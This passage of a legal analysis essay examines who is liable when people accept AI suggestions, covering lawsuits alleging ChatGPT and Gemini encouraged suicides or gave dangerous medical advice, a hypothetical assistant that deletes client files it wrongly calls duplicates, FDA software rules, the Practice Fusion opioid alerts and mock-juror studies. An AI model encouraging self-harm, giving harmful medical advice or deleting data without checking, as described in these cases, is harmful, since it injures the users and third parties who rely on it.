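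### Lawsuits over what chatbots suggested

OpenAI has raised several of these defenses in lawsuits over ChatGPT. A San Francisco court coordinated 12 such cases in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The group had grown to 33 by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most include claims of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

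In one of the best-known cases, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. In their complaint, as quoted by the Daily Journal, they allege that the chatbot offered to write the first draft of a suicide note. If so, the chatbot itself proposed a next step, as some assistants do when they end their replies with offers.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it. Such a history matters because it may mean that the death would have happened anyway, but it does not settle causation under California's "substantial factor" test, which allows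 for other causes.

The company also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). The claim that this use was unforeseeable fits poorly with the 100 referrals, because a supplier whose product responds to suicidal messages by recommending help evidently expected some users to send them. The referrals are better evidence that OpenAI took some care, but how much they count will depend on what else the chatbot wrote.

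In another family's case, the user allegedly took even less initiative. In October 2026, Charbel Habib sued over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) claim that ChatGPT led the boy, "unprompted," into conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. So far this is only one side's account, but if they can prove it, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that Mathias misused the chatbot, because reading unprompted output is not misuse.

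Two other suits allege harm from following a chatbot's medical advice. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who claims that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. These users had to carry out the advice themselves, perhaps over days or weeks, so a supplier has more room to argue that something else intervened than it would with the file assistant, which deleted the files as soon as the employee clicked.

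After a father alleged that Google's chatbot Gemini had coached his adult son to suicide, Google gave a reply similar to OpenAI's. A spokesperson said that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred the son to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

Some claimants, like the accounting firm's client, did not use the chatbot themselves. After a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, families of people who were killed or injured filed seven suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company failed to alert the authorities after flagging the shooter's account, and that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter (Michigan Public, 2026). Further suits in September alleged that public relations officials had overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the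 account. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

OpenAI cannot argue that these victims misused ChatGPT or accepted its risks, so it must rely on other defenses. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A user's decision to commit murder is also a much more plausible superseding cause than an employee's mistaken click. A ruling for OpenAI in the shooting cases would therefore do little to help the file assistant's supplier.

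Courts in these disputes have mostly decided which cases may proceed and where. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over two deaths because the California state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* likewise only let claims proceed. None of these orders decided whether a chatbot had caused a death. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families in the San Francisco cases as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

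OpenAI also argues in those cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to The San Francisco Focal. Even if it won that argument, the negligence claims could continue.

Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). To the extent that those suits concern how OpenAI presented ChatGPT to the public, they resemble the FTC's cases over misleading purchase screens, and an individual user's acceptance matters less.

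### California's ban on blaming the AI

A supplier might also argue that neither it nor the user caused the harm, because the AI made the decision. California has barred this defense since January 1, 2026, under AB 316. The law, in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and bars them from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously.

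In the file case, the supplier could not defend itself by arguing that the assistant had picked the 4,000 files on its own. The accounting firm could not make that argument either, because it used the assistant.

AB 316 leaves every defense discussed so far in place. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, Senate amendments in September 2025 clarified which defenses and evidence remain. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted." AB 316 does not itself make the supplier liable, so the client would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

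The employee's acceptance is a human act, so AB 316 does not stop the supplier from calling it a superseding cause. Because suppliers cannot blame the AI, the law could even make them more eager to blame users. A confirmation box would then give a supplier evidence of the user's acceptance, whether or not it prevented mistakes.

Courts may also struggle to separate the banned argument from a permitted one. A supplier cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously, but it can present evidence that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did. Suppose an assistant had suggested only harmless clean-ups for years and then, for reasons its developers could not explain, proposed deleting the firm's payroll system. The supplier could argue that the proposal was unforeseeable, but its explanation would be largely that the AI had acted on its own. This difficulty does not arise in the file case because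 a detector that does not compare contents will predictably mistake some originals for copies.

### What the contract can do

Suppliers' terms commonly make users responsible for checking what an AI produces. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. Under Anthropic's consumer terms that year, users were not to rely on output, or on actions taken by its products, without independent confirmation.

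OpenAI used its terms as a defense in the Raine case. Lawler reports that the company cited bans on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, on bypassing its protective measures, and on use by teenagers without a parent's consent. ThePrint quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as replying that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." A more basic problem with the defense is that American law generally lets minors cancel contracts they make.

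Edelson's reply would also apply to the file assistant. A term that requires employees to review every file is hard to reconcile with a button that approves 4,000 files at once. The supplier controls both, and a court may give more weight to the button, which is what employees see.

A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The client never agreed to the supplier's terms, so they cannot take away the client's negligence claim. The supplier could still use the terms as evidence that it had warned the firm to check the assistant's work. The terms might also require the firm to indemnify the supplier, which means reimbursing it for claims by outsiders. The firm could then bear the final cost, but the client could still sue the supplier.

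The accounting firm agreed to the terms, and courts usually let businesses decide between themselves who bears a financial loss. If the terms capped the supplier's liability at a year's fees and the firm paid $3,000 a year, the firm could recover at most $3,000 of the $100,000 it might owe the client. Courts often refuse to enforce such limits when the supplier caused the harm intentionally, and in many places also when the supplier was grossly negligent. The supplier would not lose the limit just because its detector sometimes fails, but it might if it hid a known fault.

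A consumer who used the assistant at home would have more protection. Under EU law, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it is contrary to good faith and causes a significant imbalance between the parties. A clause that made users responsible for every deletion they accepted, even when the confirmation box was misleading, might well fail this test, even for losses that the EU's product liability directive does not cover.

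A rule in the United Kingdom's Consumer Rights Act 2015 closely fits the case of the deleted holiday photographs. Under it, a trader may have to compensate a consumer if digital content supplied under a contract damages the consumer's other digital content and reasonable care would have prevented the damage. A term that excludes this liability binds the consumer only if it is fair.

In American law, whether a user's acceptance protects the supplier depends mainly on the type of harm. According to the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, disclaimers and waivers do not defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for injury to a person. They can be more effective when the loss is only financial. Clicking "I agree" would therefore protect a company less if its assistant suggested a dangerous dose than if it deleted files.

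### Whether acceptance counts as ratification

The supplier might borrow another argument, ratification, from agency law, the rules about people who act on someone else's behalf. Ratification is a person's later approval of something an agent did for them without permission, and it gives the act the same legal effect as if the agent had had permission all along.

The employee's click does not fit this definition because it came before the deletion, so at most it gave permission in advance. The assistant is not an agent in the legal sense either. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

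Ratification, or approval after the fact, fits better when a product acts first. Suppose the assistant had deleted the files overnight and asked the next morning, "Keep these changes?" If a court applied the rules of agency by analogy, the employee's "yes" would normally bind the firm only if the employee knew the important facts and had the authority to approve such an act. An employee who believed the files were duplicates did not know the most important fact, that they were a client's only records. Permission to tidy folders probably doesn't include the authority to approve destroying those records.

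Silence would be even weaker evidence. For example, the assistant might report the deletion in a weekly summary and offer to restore the files within 30 days. A manager who read the summary, understood what was missing and did nothing might have ratified the deletion. If nobody at the firm opened the summary, the firm probably would not have ratified it, although its failure to look could count as carelessness.

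Even a valid ratification would give the supplier little protection against the client. It might prevent the firm from complaining that the assistant exceeded its permission, but the firm cannot give up the client's claim against the supplier by approving the deletion. Ratification would also make the deletion the firm's own act, which would help the client's claim against the firm.

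## How medicine and investment law treat software suggestions

Doctors and investors have received suggestions from software for decades, and regulators in both fields have rules that depend on who proposed an action and how. For medical software, American regulators consider whether a doctor can check the reasoning behind a suggestion. For investments, they consider whether the broker or the client came up with the trade.

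### When medical software escapes regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which gives doctors information or recommendations about a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

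- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

The last condition matters most for suggested actions. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that suppliers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in studies. The FDA also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected information about the patient, and that suppliers put the most important information first so that doctors don't have to search for it.

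The file assistant is not medical software, but its deletion box would do badly by this standard because it did not explain how the assistant identified duplicates.

The FDA changed how it applies the conditions between 2022 and 2026:

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | The software is a device | Still a device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
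| A risk score | The software is a device | The FDA won't enforce the rules for some scores, such as a patient's long-term risk of heart disease |
| An urgent decision | Fails the conditions on recommendations and independent review | Fails the condition on independent review |
| Automation bias | A reason to distrust single recommendations and urgent advice | A reason to distrust urgent advice |

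In 2022, the FDA reasoned that a doctor who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces that passage, and FDA officials repeated the point in a 2022 webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2026 guidance omits this reasoning but still defines automation bias and warns that it increases when a doctor has no time to check.

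Under the new policy, a program can recommend one specific antibiotic without FDA review if no other choice is clinically appropriate. This makes some sense, because adding poor alternatives to a list does not help a doctor. But the supplier first judges whether only one option is appropriate, and that judgment may be exactly what the doctor needs to check.

The line between urgent and ordinary decisions is also unclear. The FDA still regulates software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not explained when a decision becomes "time critical."

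Cooley criticizes the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only one paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. That citation is weak, but the more recent trials with physicians and ChatGPT support the concern, since they found that wrong advice made diagnoses worse. Those trials are a better reason to keep the point about single recommendations than anything the FDA cited for it.

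A larger weakness is that the exemption depends on whether doctors can review the software's recommendations independently, whether or not they do. A program could explain every recommendation, and doctors might never open the explanations. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show that independent review is possible. Including a few wrong recommendations in those tests would show how often doctors actually do the review.

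Exemption from device rules does not protect a supplier from lawsuits, just as federal certification did not end the case against Cerner.

### The doctor's duty and the supplier's warning

A doctor must provide the care that a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would, and courts usually judge this by customary practice. AI makes that harder because doctors have not yet settled on when to use it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one.

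The review supports the view that doctors should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, other than that the software produced it, and should write that reason down. The employee at the accounting firm could not have given such a reason for accepting the list of duplicates. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

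Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a drug company in most of the United States can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor instead of each patient. The reasoning is that the doctor understands the drug, knows the patient and decides whether the drug suits the patient.

A supplier of medical AI could make a similar argument if it told doctors about the software's limits. The argument would work only if a doctor was involved and the warning was adequate, and it would not answer a claim that the software's design was defective. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish AI that advises a clinician from AI that advises patients directly. They cite a test in which ChatGPT was asked about combining the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid with the heart drug verapamil and wrongly reported no interaction. A prescriber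 should have caught this mistake, but a patient may have no reason to doubt the answer.

Etkin and Joralemon add that malpractice law may come to require clinicians to ask patients whether AI has given them such advice. A doctor could then be at fault for not asking about a suggestion made by someone else's product.

The learned intermediary doctrine depends on both the intermediary's knowledge and the supplier's warning. The file assistant's supplier might describe the employee as a learned intermediary between itself and the client, but the employee had no training in how software detects duplicates, and the supplier had not explained it.

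### How mock jurors judge doctors

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether people hold doctors liable for following or rejecting AI advice. Each of 2,000 American adults received one of four scenarios, in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient suffered harm in every scenario.

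Participants judged doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care more favorably than doctors who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care did not protect doctors in the same way, even though they had given standard care instead. Following AI advice therefore seemed less risky for doctors than many legal scholars had expected.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a later experiment about two cases in which radiologists missed something on a scan, a brain bleed in a stroke patient and an abnormality in another patient's chest. The researchers assigned participants to one of five conditions. One group read nothing about AI. The other four read that the AI had either found the problem or missed it too, with or without information on how often the AI was wrong.

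In the brain bleed case, 56.3 percent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 72.9 percent did when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, 50 percent did, which was not significantly different from having no AI. Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, which puts the number of participants at 1,334. This makes sense, because ignoring an AI's warning looks less careless if many of its warnings are false alarms.

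Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing an AI's result also affects how people judge a mistake. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged, and a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage. Some were told that the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and others that the radiologist had read it both before and after. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the study with 282 participants, 74.7 percent sided with the patient after a single reading and 52.9 percent after two. Reading the scan independently first apparently made the radiologist seem more careful.

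These results complicate the argument that a user is free to refuse. If rejecting AI advice makes a doctor more likely to lose a lawsuit, a doctor with doubts has a reason to accept it anyway. An office worker could face similar pressure from a manager who asks why they ignored the assistant. Refusing still carries no penalty in the file case, but it may in a workplace that records every refusal.

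Mock jurors read a short description and answer alone, without hearing from experts or deliberating. The results also may not apply outside the United States. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some legal systems court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, determine a doctor's liability.

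### Practice Fusion's paid alert

These experiments gave the AI no reason to favor one answer, but Practice Fusion had a financial reason to favor opioids. The company supplied free electronic health records to tens of thousands of American healthcare providers. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), it admitted what it had done.

Practice Fusion sold drug companies alerts in its software. In 2013, it began discussions with an opioid maker that the government called "Pharma Co. X," later identified as Purdue Pharma. They considered a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but instead developed an alert to increase sales of extended-release opioids. These release the drug slowly and carry greater risks of overdose and death than immediate-release opioids.

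Practice Fusion estimated that the alert would bring the drug company 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in additional revenue. An employee told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal." The plan was to explain it to the client in person. The $959,700 contract took effect in March 2016 and stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of the drug company's products.

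The software started showing the alerts that July, in three steps:

1. It encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored at least 4 twice within three months, or had a chronic pain diagnosis, it suggested a questionnaire about the pain.
3. If the patient had scored at least 4 twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire, it prompted the doctor to create a treatment plan from a drop-down menu.

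The menu listed nine options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and referral to a specialist. One was "Opioid Therapy", with extended-release opioids in parentheses. Nothing on the menu indicated that these drugs were for severe pain that other treatments could not control. New federal guidelines, which both companies had reviewed while designing the alert, preferred non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and advised doctors who did prescribe opioids to start with immediate-release ones.

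By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits. In December, Practice Fusion presented data to the drug company showing that extended-release opioids were the least effective of the treatments it compared. Only 39 percent of patients who took them reported less pain. A lawyer for the drug company considered pausing the program, but it continued until spring 2019. By then, the alerts had appeared more than 230 million times.

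Practice Fusion also admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison alone does not show that the alerts caused the difference, because the two groups might have had different patients.

Li and Zhou (2025) provide better evidence in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*. They compared Medicare prescriptions by 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion's software with those by similar physicians in the same areas who used other software. Before the alerts, prescribing followed similar trends in both groups. From 2016 to 2018, Practice Fusion's users made about 5.9 percent more claims for long-acting opioids than expected from the comparison, or about 0.8 extra claims per physician each year. Their claims for short-acting opioids did not change significantly,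 which supports attributing the increase to the alerts.

The average number of long-acting opioid claims actually fell in both groups, as doctors and regulators became more cautious. It just fell more slowly among Practice Fusion's users:

| Period | Practice Fusion users | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the alerts | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 2016–2018, with the alerts | 13.7 | 13.9 |
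| 2019–2021, after the alerts | 9.5 | 8.7 |

The effect continued after the alerts ended. From 2019 to 2021, the estimated difference was 11.6 percent, and it was similar for physicians who had new patients because they had moved or changed employers. Li and Zhou conclude that the alerts had changed the physicians' habits. The effect was smaller in states where the settlement attracted more public attention, so telling users about a biased suggestion may do more good than quietly removing it.

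The study was not a randomized experiment, and other differences between the groups may have emerged after 2016. Li and Zhou also knew which software each physician had adopted, but not how physicians responded to particular alerts.

### Why the doctors' signatures did not protect the supplier

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, only part of which was for the opioid alerts. Covington breaks the total down into $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $118.6 million to settle civil claims, including allegations that the company had obtained government certification under false pretenses. The government also alleged similar arrangements with 13 other drug companies.

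Each doctor remained free to ignore the alert, and no patient received an opioid without a prescription. But the Anti-Kickback Statute prohibits taking payment for "arranging for or recommending" something a federal health program may pay for. Practice Fusion broke the law by soliciting and accepting money for a recommendation. Prosecutors did not have to prove that a doctor followed it or that a patient was harmed.

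An individual patient would have had much more trouble proving that the alert caused their prescription. By the method used earlier for dark patterns, a 5.9 percent increase means that the alerts caused at least about 6 percent of the long-acting opioid claims by physicians who used the software. That is far below the "more likely than not" standard, so a patient would need other evidence of causation. A law against paid recommendations avoids this problem by penalizing the payment arrangement itself.

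The doctors' approval also meant less than it seemed to, because they did not know that a drug company's marketers had helped design the menu. They may have known that opioids were risky, but they couldn't discount a biased recommendation without knowing about the bias.

The case also shows a limit of the FDA's 2022 preference for lists over single recommendations. Practice Fusion gave doctors nine options, and the list still influenced them. Requiring the company to disclose who paid for the list, or to include the guidelines' warnings, would have addressed the problem more directly.

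### When a message becomes investment advice

An American broker's duties depend on whether it recommended the trade. If a client orders 100 shares unprompted, the broker must carry out the order properly and seek the best price reasonably available, but it generally does not have to consider whether the purchase is wise. If the broker recommended the shares, it must consider that too.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a recommendation. In 2001, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, now called FINRA, explained how to apply the term to websites and emails. A message is more likely to be a recommendation if a reasonable person would see it as a "call to action," meaning a suggestion to make a trade. The more closely it is tailored to a particular customer and investment, the more likely it is to qualify. Neither the broker's intent nor a disclaimer settles the question, and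 it makes no difference whether a person or a computer sent the message.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, kept this approach in Regulation Best Interest, which has applied to brokers since June 2020. A broker that makes a recommendation to an ordinary investor must:

- understand the investment's risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in that customer's best interest
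- disclose important facts about the recommendation, including conflicts of interest
- have written policies for dealing with those conflicts.

The broker also must not put its own interests ahead of the customer's. These duties apply even though the customer normally has to approve the trade. They would have little purpose otherwise, because a customer can refuse any recommendation.

Here is how the test would probably apply to messages in a trading app:

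| Message | Probably a recommendation? |
|---|---|
| "Your order for 10 shares is complete" | No, because it only reports on the customer's own trade |
| "This stock has fallen 5 percent," after the customer asked for such an alert | No, because the customer chose the stock and the trigger |
| A page of the day's most traded stocks | Usually not, but sending it to selected customers with a "Buy" button would make it more likely |
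| "You own two airline stocks. Add this one?" | Yes, because it proposes a specific purchase based on the customer's portfolio |

The file assistant's box resembles the last row because it proposed a specific action to a specific person, based on the files in the firm's drive. If the supplier had owed duties like a broker's, it would have needed a reasonable basis for calling the files duplicates, and matching names and sizes would hardly have been enough. If the employee had instead asked for a list of files with identical names, the assistant would have been more like a broker carrying out an order.

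### The Massachusetts case against Robinhood

A case against Robinhood, a trading app popular with new investors, raised the question of when an app's design amounts to advice. In December 2020, Massachusetts securities regulators accused the company of using game-like features, including on-screen confetti, notifications and lists of popular stocks, to encourage frequent trading. They alleged that one customer with no investment experience had made more than 12,700 trades in just over six months.

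The regulators relied partly on a new state rule that was stricter than Regulation Best Interest. The rule required brokers to act as fiduciaries when they gave investment advice, meaning they owed customers the utmost care and loyalty. Robinhood replied that its customers directed their own trades and that it made no recommendations. It also challenged the rule in court. A judge struck it down in 2022, but the state's highest court restored it in August 2023.

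That decision established that Massachusetts could adopt the rule but did not determine whether Robinhood had broken it. The company settled in January 2024 for $7.5 million, which also covered a separate data breach case, and agreed to change how its app engaged customers. No court decided whether the notifications or lists were recommendations.

The "call to action" test would fit some of these features better than others. A notification that names a stock is close to a suggestion to buy it. Confetti after a trade is hard to call a recommendation because it doesn't name another trade, though it might make the customer want to trade again. A test applied to one message at a time can miss a design that encourages too much trading overall.

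In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have covered more of these designs. Brokers and investment advisers would have had to eliminate or neutralize certain conflicts of interest whenever they used predictive technology to interact with investors, even if they made no recommendation. Industry critics argued that the rule would cover ordinary software, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. Brokers' duties under Regulation Best Interest still depend on whether a prompt counts as a recommendation.

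### Professionals who rely on AI in the UK

Doctors and brokers have special rules, but many other professionals, including accountants, work under general negligence law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that publishes nonbinding statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered these professionals' legal position in a 2026 statement.

According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the taskforce concluded that professionals could be negligent for using AI inappropriately, choosing an unsuitable model or failing to validate its output. They could also be negligent for not using AI where a competent professional would have. Like the doctors in the mock-juror studies, they may face criticism whether they accept help from AI or refuse it.

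The statement would support the client's claim against the accounting firm. The firm could be vicariously liable for how its employee used the assistant, though not for the assistant's own actions. It could also be negligent itself if it let the assistant delete client records without having anyone check the lists.

The taskforce's approach to false statements by chatbots is more relevant to the supplier. The taskforce suggests looking for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than in the output itself. The decision to release a detector that did not compare contents would then matter more than the word "duplicates." The taskforce also thinks that someone who merely passes on information as AI output, without knowing whether it is true, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. A supplier could try to use this by labeling every suggestion "AI-generated."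 That might help it defend against a claim about a false statement, but not one about the deletion.

### Which rules would suit consumer products

The rules for brokers would be the easiest to apply to AI products, because they don't assume the customer is an expert. Someone whose home assistant offers to delete "duplicate" holiday photographs is much like an inexperienced investor. Both can refuse, but they depend on whoever makes the suggestion to have a good reason for it. If the assistant's supplier had a duty to have a reasonable basis for its suggestions, it would have to compare the photographs before offering to delete any.

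The principle behind rules on hidden payments would also apply to consumer software. Suppose a storage company pays the supplier whenever a "drive almost full" warning leads someone to buy more space. The customer needs to know about the payment to judge the warning, just as the doctors needed to know who had paid for the opioid menu. The Anti-Kickback Statute would not apply because no federal health program is involved, so a regulator would have to rely on consumer law against deception.

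Rules that rely on a professional's judgment work poorly for consumer products. A doctor may be able to review the evidence for a drug recommendation, but most patients cannot, so the FDA does not extend the exemption to software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers. It has been lenient with apps that help patients manage a condition without suggesting a specific treatment. The learned-intermediary doctrine is even less useful to a supplier of consumer products, because nobody with relevant training stands between the product and the person who accepts its suggestion.

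Training also gives professionals only partial protection. Practice Fusion's users were qualified to prescribe opioids, and the alerts still affected them. Li and Zhou found that physicians with more experience of long-acting opioids were less susceptible, so the protection seems to come from knowledge of the particular decision.

Applying a broker's duties to every consumer suggestion would be excessive. A supplier should not have to compile evidence before its assistant offers to mute a group chat, since the user can unmute it. The case for such duties is much stronger when an assistant proposes to delete photos permanently, move someone's savings or change a dose of medicine.

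## How fault and payment are divided

Suppose the client sues, and a jury puts 55 percent of the fault on the employee, 35 percent on the supplier and 10 percent on the client, which handed over its only originals without keeping copies. A jury more troubled by the word "duplicates" might give the supplier a larger share. Even with these percentages, the client could collect anywhere from nothing to $90,000, depending on the state's rules and who has money.

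### Turning percentages into payments

Under comparative fault, the client's compensation falls by its own 10 percent, which leaves $90,000 for the defendants to pay.

States differ on whether one defendant must cover another's share. Under separate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The supplier owes $35,000 and the employee owes $55,000, so the client gets only $35,000 if the employee can't pay and no employer has to pay instead. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole $90,000 from the supplier, which must then recover the employee's share itself and bears the loss if the employee can't pay.

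Many states compromise. In some, only a defendant with most of the fault has to cover the other defendants' shares. The supplier would then owe at most $35,000, but whoever is liable for the employee's 55 percent could owe $90,000. Other states reassign a share that nobody can collect. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that American law usually divides such a share in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. If the employee's $55,000 were uncollectible, the supplier would take on 35/45 of it and the client 10/45, so the supplier would pay $77,778 in total.

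Under contributory negligence, the harshest rule for victims, a claimant with any share of the fault recovers nothing. The client, at 10 percent fault, would therefore lose the other $90,000. Only a few states, including Maryland and Virginia, still use this rule. A more common rule bars claimants only if they bear about half of the fault or more, so it would not bar this client.

| Rule | Client's total if everyone can pay | Client's total if only the supplier can pay |
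|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault, separate liability | $90,000 | $35,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability only for a majority share | $90,000 | $35,000 |
| Comparative fault, uncollectible share reassigned | $90,000 | $77,778 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

### The employer and claims between defendants

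The employee was probably doing their job when they clicked Accept, so the accounting firm would be liable for the employee's whole 55 percent. Under the American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment, this is true whichever rule applies between the defendants. Even with separate liability, the client could collect $55,000 from the firm and $35,000 from the supplier, despite the employee's lack of money.

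The firm may also be at fault itself, for letting the assistant delete files from a drive that had no backups. Suppose the jury splits the 55 percent into 30 for the employee and 25 for the firm. Neither share is a majority, but the firm is liable for both. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64 percent total exceeded the state's 60 percent threshold for holding the employer jointly and severally liable. By the same reasoning, the accounting firm could owe the client the full $90,000 in a state with a majority threshold.

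A defendant that pays more than its share can usually claim the excess from the others. If the client collected $90,000 from the firm, the firm could seek $35,000 from the supplier. But if their contract capped the supplier's liability at $3,000, the firm might recover only $3,000 and bear the remaining $87,000. If the client collected from the supplier instead, the supplier could seek $55,000 from the firm, or possibly all $90,000 if the firm had agreed to indemnify it.

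In many places, an employer can also ask a careless employee to reimburse it. Employers rarely do, since most employees could not pay.

### What mock jurors do with the AI's share

No court can order the assistant to pay, but jurors may still think that it was at fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame. They recruited 199 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, an online research platform, and taught them a simplified legal test of fault. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

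| Case | What happened | Answers that blamed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with AI and other tools, and a scammer used one of the recordings to trick her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man passed on an AI's diet plan and added his own advice to fast, which damaged his friend's kidneys | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's novel to an AI, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
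| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbor's business data | 37.1% |

None of the cases began with an unrequested suggestion from an AI. The data loss case is the closest to the file case, but there the AI acted on a vague request and deleted the data without asking anyone. The study therefore doesn't show how jurors would treat a user who accepted a suggestion.

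In the first phase of the experiment, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. In the second, they learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law bases payment on fault and divided it once more while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

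Of the 190 participants who passed attention checks on both cases, 69 (about 36 percent) blamed the AI in at least one case. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Participants who saw AI systems as more humanlike were, at most, slightly more likely to assign them fault.

The AI received some of the fault in 97 answers. Nguyen and colleagues measured where its share went in two ways. The absolute measure assumes that the company should absorb all of it. The proportional measure assumes that everyone's share should grow at the same rate, as if the AI had never been on the list. One participant's answers about the leaked manuscript show the difference:

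| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Absolute benchmark | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Proportional benchmark | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Participant's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |

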